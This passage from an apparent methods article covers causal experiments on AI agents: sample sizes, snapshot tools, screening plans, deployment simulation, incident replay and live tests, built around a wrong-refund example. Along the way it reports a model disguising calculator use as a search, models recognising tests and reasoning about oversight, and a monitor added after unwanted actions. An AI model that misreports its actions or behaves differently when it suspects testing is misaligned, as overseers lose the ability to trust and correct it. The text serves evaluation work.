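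One wrong test also sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If the success rate drops from 90% to 10% and the experimenters decide each test by the majority of five continuations, all six tests are correct about 95% of the time. If it drops from 60% to 20%, and three of the tests fall on each side of the drop, all six are correct only about 27% of the time.

### Runs per arm

Experimenters usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. With n runs per arm, the difference between two observed rates has a standard error of about √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n), where p̄ is the average of the two true rates. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be another 0.84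 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p̄(1 − p̄) / d² ≈ 16 × p̄(1 − p̄) / d²

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 24% and 60% (bad history in the refund case, with bad records) | about 30 |
| 30% and 50% | about 96 |
| 4% and 10% (bad history in the refund case, with clean records) | about 290 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,400 |

With 96 continuations per step instead of five, the full search of the 60-step run would take about 176,000 steps. Five continuations can show a drop from 90% to 10%, but not a moderate change at a particular step.

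Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. An estimate of an interaction combines the random errors of four arms instead of two, so each arm needs about twice as many runs, and there are twice as many arms.

When an experiment covers many failures, adding failures usually helps more than running extra continuations of each one. *ReplayRCA*, which had 62 failures, estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two of its leading diagnosing models would take about 84, and detecting a 5-point difference about 337. Using one continuation per arm instead of five would have changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average, because the failures differ so much from one another.

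Many safety evaluations look for behavior so rare that it may never appear. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a case, a rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. If an agent leaks no passwords in 300 test runs, it could still leak passwords in 1% of runs, or 100 times in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a leak.

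### Tasks that share a session

These formulas assume independent runs. Tasks in the same session are not independent, because they share a history. If an agent writes a faulty script during its second task, the script can spoil the next ten. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per session, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a session are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sessions, and 1 if every task in a session has the same result. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

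Froger and colleagues had 420 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in only 11 sequences, about 38 tasks each. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.9, and the 420 tasks would be worth about 147 independent ones. Their 255 GAIA2 tasks, in 20 sequences, would be worth about 161, slightly more than the larger set. Each task added to a sequence contributes less than the one before, and at this ρ, 11 sequences can never be worth more than 11 / 0.05 = 220 independent tasks, however long they are.

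The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and the sequences also vary in length. Froger and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sequences, which does not require an estimate of ρ. With as few as 11 sequences, however, margins calculated this way tend to be too small.

Continuations from one snapshot also share a history. A hundred of them can measure precisely how often the shop's agent pays a wrong refund in that situation, but they provide little more evidence about the agent in general than a single case would.

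### From 792 attempts to 62 usable failures

Finding suitable failures can cost more than expected. *ReplayRCA* started with 792 attempts at its simulated office tasks and lost most of them along the way:

| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| First attempts | 792 |
| Clean failures, not caused by technical errors or running out of steps | 124 |
| Systematic failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three attempts | 78 |
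| Usable failures, in which the agent rarely recovered when restarted | 62 |

Each of the 124 clean failures needed two more attempts, which brought the total to 1,040 full runs, or about 17 per usable failure. The last stage required another five continuations per candidate.

Because of this selection, the results describe only systematic failures, and 46 of the 124 clean failures were not systematic. A diagnosing model that repairs half of the systematic failures may do better or worse on mistakes that an agent makes only occasionally. All 62 failures also came from small models and from two of the three kinds of task. The third kind, recording damaged stock, produced no usable failures.

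Stronger agents require more attempts because they produce fewer usable failures. Qwen 3.8 Flash made 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks (70 tasks at three levels of difficulty). Only three of its failures were systematic, and it recovered from each of them in at least 60% of restarts, so none was usable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 usable failures on 20 of the same tasks. By the 3/n rule, Qwen's true yield could be at most about 1.4%, or one usable failure per 70 attempts. Collecting 62 usable failures would then take at least 4,300 attempts. An evaluator who wants to study a strong agent's failures may therefore have to use harder tasks, or accept failures that don't always recur and run more continuations to compensate.

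The whole *ReplayRCA* study, including pilots, used 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, that would cost about $1,500. Its 6,258 continuations took 39,451 steps, about six each, because most interventions came late in the run. Redrawing every step of all 62 failures five times would have taken at least 685,000 steps. *ReplayRCA* estimates that continuations by a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing per intervention.

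### Restoring a snapshot or repeating the prefix

Every continuation also needs a copy of the environment as it was at the chosen step. *DeltaBox* compares several ways to get one, using recorded runs of a coding agent that often backtracked:

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executing the recorded actions | 0.31 s, for a copy of the original files | 14.2 s |
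| CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving running programs, plus a copy of the files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is fast because it records only what changed since the last checkpoint. It saves the running program by making a frozen copy that shares unchanged memory with the original, and restores the program by copying the frozen one. If it has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it loads a saved image instead, which takes about 9 milliseconds. It saves while the agent waits for the model's reply, so saving adds no delay.

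In the search of the 60-step run, restoring would take much less time than running the new steps, whichever method is used. If each new step takes five seconds, the 9,150 steps take almost 13 hours of running time. At the average times in the table, the 300 restorations would add 71 minutes with re-execution, which is less than a tenth of that running time, two minutes with E2B and less than a second with DeltaBox.

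Snapshots are much more valuable when the prefix contains slow commands. If the first 40 steps include an hour of building and testing software, re-executing them for 100 continuations takes 100 hours of computing, whereas with a snapshot that hour is needed only once.

The two methods can be combined. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) saves snapshots at selected steps and repeats the few tool calls in between. The system is designed for training, where agents often repeat the same opening moves. Reusing the snapshots and running likely tool calls in advance shortened a round of training runs from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes.

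*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a framework that rebuilds its state from a log. It reads earlier model replies and tool results from a cache, so returning to a step requires no new calls.

Other systems from 2026 handle environments that are harder to copy, though their times come from different workloads and are not directly comparable:

- **Large programs.** Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, reduced the time to copy a live session of a chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. Their software needs neither administrator rights nor changes to the operating system, so researchers can use it on shared computers.
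- **Desktops.** Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, made 16 copies of a running desktop in about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 seconds using CRIU.
- **Plain archives.** *RippleCP* (2026) simply archives a coding agent's files and transcript. Saving takes 4.4 seconds on average and restoring takes 9.7, but the archive leaves out running programs.

Fast copying does not guarantee that the arms are isolated. DeltaBox runs many branches in one virtual machine, and the branches share any files outside the directory that DeltaBox manages. If the shop's agent kept its notes in such a file, the agent in one arm could read notes from another. The experimenters would have to move the notes into the managed directory or use a separate virtual machine for each arm.

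DeltaBox also cannot undo a change in an outside database. *Planarian* can undo some operations by recording the original values and later writing them back, and it rejects any request it cannot reverse. But if a database can undo changes but cannot create separate branches, Planarian does not let the copies of a run use it, so the arms would have to run one after another instead of in parallel.

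### Cheap screening, then fresh runs

Suppose the shop suspects eight items in its agent's past, including the old message, the note, the script and the order record. Testing each item with 96 runs, plus 96 runs with nothing changed, would take 864 runs. A staged plan needs about half as many:

1. **Measure the baseline.** Restore the failed run just before the refund and continue it 20 times unchanged. If wrong refunds are rare, choose another failure, because small rates need large samples.
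2. **Correct or remove all eight items.** Continue the run 20 times without the suspected faults. With a baseline of 60%, this is enough to detect a fall to about 17%. If the rate barely changes, look at the model and its standing instructions first.
3. **Screen the items together.** In 100 more continuations, toss a coin for each item to decide whether to correct or remove it, as in a factorial design. Each item is then present in about 50 continuations and absent from about 50.
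4. **Confirm the leading candidates.** Test the two strongest candidates in new runs with other customers. Use three arms of 96 runs: one unchanged, and one for each candidate.

The plan takes 428 runs, of which the first 140 are short screening runs. If each of these takes five steps from the snapshot, they add up to 700 steps, while the 288 new runs of 60 steps each add up to 17,280. Screening would then take about 4% of the steps.

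The screening stage can use a looser significance level, such as 20%, because a false alarm only adds a candidate for later testing. At that level, 50 runs on each side can detect a difference of about 21 points. If none of the eight items mattered, one or two would still look promising by chance.

Random removal also helps when the note and the script both contain the wrong limit, so that removing only one has no effect. In the screening stage, half of the runs without the note also lack the script. At the earlier rates of 60% with either copy and 4% with neither, removing the note lowers the rate by an average of 28 percentage points, and so does removing the script.

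The screening estimates are likely to be too high for the items that pass. An item with a true effect of 10 points needs some luck to pass, and when it does, its estimated effect averages almost 20. Järviniemi and colleagues warn about the same regression to the mean in scenarios tuned to produce misbehavior. The shop should therefore base the number of runs in the final stage on the smallest effect worth acting on, and estimate the effect from those runs alone.

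New runs also show whether the finding extends beyond one snapshot, but wrong refunds may be much rarer in them. If the rate is 2% and correcting the note would halve it, each arm needs about 2,400 runs. The shop can use fewer runs if it tests only requests made between 30 and 60 days after purchase, where the wrong limit changes the answer. The result then applies only to those requests, so the shop needs to know how common they are to predict how many wrong refunds the correction will prevent overall.

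## Applying these experiments to deployed agents

A deployed agent acts on real accounts, so an experimenter can't just restore a run and let it continue. A hundred continuations of the refund run could pay the customer $180 a hundred times, and restoring the run wouldn't reverse those payments. The logs contain private conversations that outside evaluators rarely see, and the logs often omit information needed to restore a run. The worst failures may also be so rare that nobody has an example to restore.

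A company can work around these problems by using simulated tools to experiment on recorded conversations, or by randomizing a limited share of its live traffic.

### Forecasting a new model's behavior from old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether old conversations can predict how often a new model will misbehave. The steps are:

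1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and count the known kinds with automated graders.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

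The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. It covered the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehavior, ranging from hateful content to inventing a tool's results.

One baseline was OpenAI's existing test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the test set did so in 7. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so the results over all 27 comparisons also matter. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the test set in 16.

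A simpler baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered a statistical test comparing the simulation with this baseline for GPT-5.4, and they found no significant advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline's in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but in only 3 of the other 9.

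The researchers made their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse. In the final analysis, the simulation predicted rates better than the test set did (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmed because the corrections came so late.

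### A forecast wrong by a factor of 21

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2.

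The same behavior is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies showed that the method would have revealed it before release.

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model (prefix mismatch), or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service (environment mismatch). To separate the two, Williams and colleagues added an arm in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. Let r(A, B) be the simulated rate when model A continues conversations from model B's deployment:

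forecast / real rate = [r(5.4, 5.2) / r(5.4, 5.4)] × [r(5.4, 5.4) / real rate of 5.4]

The first factor is the prefix mismatch and the second is the environment mismatch. Without the environment mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The calculator forecast was off 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software used for the simulation and for the real service.

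The two factors can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that both mismatches are small. The extra arm can show that they are, because it compares the same model's behavior on unaltered histories with its real behavior, much as a replay certificate does. But it requires conversations from the new model's own deployment, so evaluators can run it only after release.

### Fewer signs of a test

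Real conversations also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, using separate copies of the model as judges.

| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge classified the run as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
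| Model reasoned about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. In a real forecast, the new model continues replies that an older model wrote. This amounts to a prefill, which some models can recognize. The low rates in the table don't show whether a new model would recognize one.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

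A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. Letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the very harm that the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' results. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with a GPT-5.4 coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. The tool simulator had four aids:

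- the original run, so that it could repeat the recorded result of an identical call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services

Realism was measured by showing a GPT-5.4 judge the real ending and the simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart, though a stronger judge might still be able to.

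Giving the simulator the original run could bias a causal experiment. An agent with an unedited history will often repeat its original calls, so the simulator can copy the real results. An agent with an edited history is more likely to make new calls, for which the simulator has to generate results. The arms then differ in realism as well as in history. The experimenter can measure realism separately in each arm, or withhold the original run from the simulator in both.

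Outside evaluators lack good data for this kind of simulation. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others.

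### From changing the model to changing a channel

Deployment simulation replaces the model and keeps the conversation, so it can't show whether an agent's notes or old messages cause its misbehavior. The same equipment could test a channel if the experimenter kept the model and changed the prefix instead. For example, the experimenter could take real conversations in which the harness had loaded memory entries, and regenerate the next reply with and without them:

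Average effect = E_h [ P(Y = 1 | h) − P(Y = 1 | h without the memory entries) ]

Here h is a history drawn at random from real use, and Y = 1 means the reply contains the misbehavior. The quantity is a controlled direct effect averaged over the situations the agent meets in use, rather than measured from a single snapshot.

Both arms would run in the same simulator, which removes part of the environment mismatch. If the simulator makes the behavior five times too rare in both arms, the ratio of the two rates is still correct, but the difference between them is five times too small.

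Williams and colleagues did not run such an experiment. If removing the memory entries halved a rate of 100 per 100,000 replies, the experiment would need about 48,000 replies per arm to detect the change. Regenerating one reply would also miss an effect that builds up over many steps, such as when a note leads the agent to write a faulty script.

### Evaluations built from incidents

Some failures become apparent only after an agent is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It then trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and gave users more control before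 restoring limited access.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't report counts, and it notes that replayed runs may not repeat the original action because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.

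Replaying the same environments with the old model and old safeguards would serve as a placebo arm, showing how often an incident fails to recur when nothing has changed. OpenAI also changed several things at once. Running the old and new models, each with and without the monitor, would separate the effect of training from the effect of monitoring.

### What the logs have to contain

To replay an incident, the company needs a detailed enough log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a log can include every action and still be nearly useless if each entry records only that the agent called a tool. In the refund case, the entry would also have to include the order number, the date returned by the lookup and any approval for the payment.

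*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to score this. For each property of a decision, the score is the share of required items in the log. A claim about the decision gets the lowest score among the properties it depends on. Suppose the shop claims that its agent broke the returns policy. The log has all four required items about the action (the tool, its arguments, its result and the change it made), but only one of three about the policy in force. The action scores 1 and the policy scores 1/3, so the claim scores 1/3.

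Solozobov also lists what a log must provide before anyone can replay a decision under changed conditions. Most of the list, such as the exact model version and the full input, also belongs in a complete snapshot. The list goes beyond a snapshot by including what any monitor was shown and the permissions and policies in force.

Solozobov's software uses 12 simpler checks. Four example logs, three real and one artificial, scored between 0.458 and 0.833. The artificial log scored highest, and none of the four met the conditions for replay. That failure was partly due to the software's design, because it never gives full marks on one of the three checks it uses for replay. None of the three real logs identified the exact model version, which is more informative. But three logs are a very small sample, and Solozobov chose the required items without testing whether they are enough for a successful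 replay.

Even a complete log may be too long to read. The UK AI Security Institute has a tool that puts recorded events, such as compactions and messages from people, on one timeline with a language model's labels for the agent's activities. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to a research project by a Claude Opus 4.7 agent, which launched 79 subagents and went through eight compactions. The tool found 922 cases in which one session accessed a file that another had written, but could not determine the purpose of the access in 558 of them. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that harnesses also record file versions and what each read returned. An experimenter would need both records to replace a file with the version the agent saw.

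A timeline can suggest causes to test, but it can also mislead. In this run, the agent began a new phase of work within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages (32%) from its human operator. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this is not a causal effect. It may not even be an association. The run had 129 phases over 580 model outputs, so if the phase changes had been scattered at random, one would have followed within three steps of about half of all points.

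### Randomizing live traffic

In a live experiment, or A/B test, the company randomly assigns new customers to different versions of the agent and compares the results. This doesn't require restoring a run or simulating a customer. It measures the total effect of the change under real conditions, but a bad version harms real customers.

The Brazilian bank Nubank screens new versions of its agents in simulation before testing them live. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a language model plays the customer and simulated tools answer the agent's calls, so nothing reaches the bank's systems. Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for an agent that handles questions about bank cards. In the live test that followed, the replacement, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points,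 with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finish without asking for a person. It would be a dangerous measure for the refund agent, because a customer who receives a refund she isn't entitled to has no reason to ask for a person. The shop would have to check a random sample of refunds against the correct dates and policy.

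Live tests can also rank two versions differently from tests on recorded conversations, because users react to the replies they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 users per model ask for help with an email. They try something harder after an excellent reply, ask for another routine email after an adequate one, and leave after an unusable one.

| Usable replies | Model A | Model B |
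|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second-round requests | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Model B is at least as good at both kinds of request, but it does worse in the live test because its better replies lead users to send harder requests. A test on fixed prompts would favor B. Fixed prompts, like the replayed user messages in Turn Surgery, leave out the effect of a model's replies on what users write later. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate for each kind, which would show why B's average is lower.

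### When the arms share a memory

Random assignment doesn't keep the arms separate if the agents write to the same memory store. Some systems share memory between users on purpose, such as the one in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which passes on reusable experience but keeps personal preferences separate. Sharing can also be accidental. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a search of a shared store returned another user's entries.

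Suppose the shop tests a rule that stops its agent from saving statements about the returns policy. Half of its conversations use the rule and half don't. With invented figures:

| Wrong refunds | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory stores | 15% | 40% |
| One shared store | 40% | 40% |

When both arms share a store, an agent without the rule saves the wrong limit there, and agents in both arms read it. The test shows no effect, although giving every agent the rule would lower the rate by 25 percentage points.

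*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a similar effect in a field experiment on a recommendation system, which recommended recent content more often to one group of users. The control group also began to consume more of it, although its algorithm had not changed, because both algorithms learned from the same data.

Sharing can even make the worse version look better. In the mathematical analysis, this happens when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little. It benefits from the other algorithm's discoveries without doing the exploration itself. By analogy, an agent that never checks the returns policy might look faster and equally accurate, as long as a more careful agent keeps saving correct notes for both.

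Giving each arm its own store prevents this, but each agent then learns from fewer conversations. The shop could instead alternate between the two versions over time, but unless it restores the store at every switch, a note saved under one version can affect the next. It could also keep the shared store and gradually send more traffic to the version that looks better. If overall results get worse as that version's share grows, the comparison probably favored the wrong version.

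### The wrong refund, from log to regression test

The original refund case had four suspected causes: the agent's first-day message, the note, the script and the damaged order record. An investigation could proceed as follows, again with invented figures.

Before anyone repairs anything, the shop suspends automatic refunds and copies the conversation, memory store, files and order database. It also records the model version, harness version and time. The copies come first because the engineers could not reproduce the failure from a corrected order record. The log shows that the message and the note were in the prompt, that the agent ran the script, and that the order lookup returned the wrong date. Each could have contributed, so the engineers keep all four on the list of possible causes.

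They then restore the run to just before the customer's request and set the clock to that day. Simulated payment and email services replace the real ones, and a language model plays the customer. The agent pays in 19 of 20 unchanged continuations, which shows that the failure is reproducible. With all four items corrected, it pays in 1 of 20, so at least one of them contributes to the failure.

In another 100 continuations, they screen the four items together. Correcting the record lowers the rate of wrong refunds by about 50 percentage points on average, and correcting the script lowers it by about 40. The message and the note make no visible difference. The engineers then test the four combinations of script and record, with 100 new continuations of each:

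| Wrong refunds | Wrong date in the record | Correct date |
|---|---|---|
| Script with the 60-day limit | 95% | 80% |
| Script with the 30-day limit | 95% | 5% |

Correcting only the script leaves the rate at 80%, because the damaged record makes the order look 15 days old. Correcting only the record also leaves it at 80%, because the script still accepts a purchase made 45 days ago. An engineer who had tested only the script would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

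These results come from one customer's request, so the engineers run the agent on requests from other customers who bought between 30 and 60 days ago and whose records are correct. The agent pays 76 of 96 refunds with the old script and 6 of 96 with the corrected one. The old script therefore affects other customers' requests too, so the shop searches for earlier refunds approved with it.

The engineers still need to know where the script's limit came from. They restore the agent to its state on the second day, just before it wrote the script, and record which limit each new script uses. With the wrong note in memory, 27 of 30 new scripts have the 60-day limit, compared with 1 of 30 when the note is correct. The wrong note therefore led to the faulty script, even though correcting it on the third day was too late to help. The database log shows that a faulty import program, not the agent,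 changed the purchase date, so the shop repairs that program separately.

Finally, the shop changes the harness so that any policy figure in a script must come from the current policy page. It keeps the second-day snapshot, with the wrong note still in memory, as a regression test to run whenever the model or harness changes. The test uses 60 runs because fewer could easily miss an occasional failure, and even 60 without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. The engineers also run the test on the old version, which should still fail. If it doesn't, the restored environment may no longer reproduce the problem, and a pass by the new version would be little evidence that the fix works. They also include customers entitled to a refund in the test, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass.
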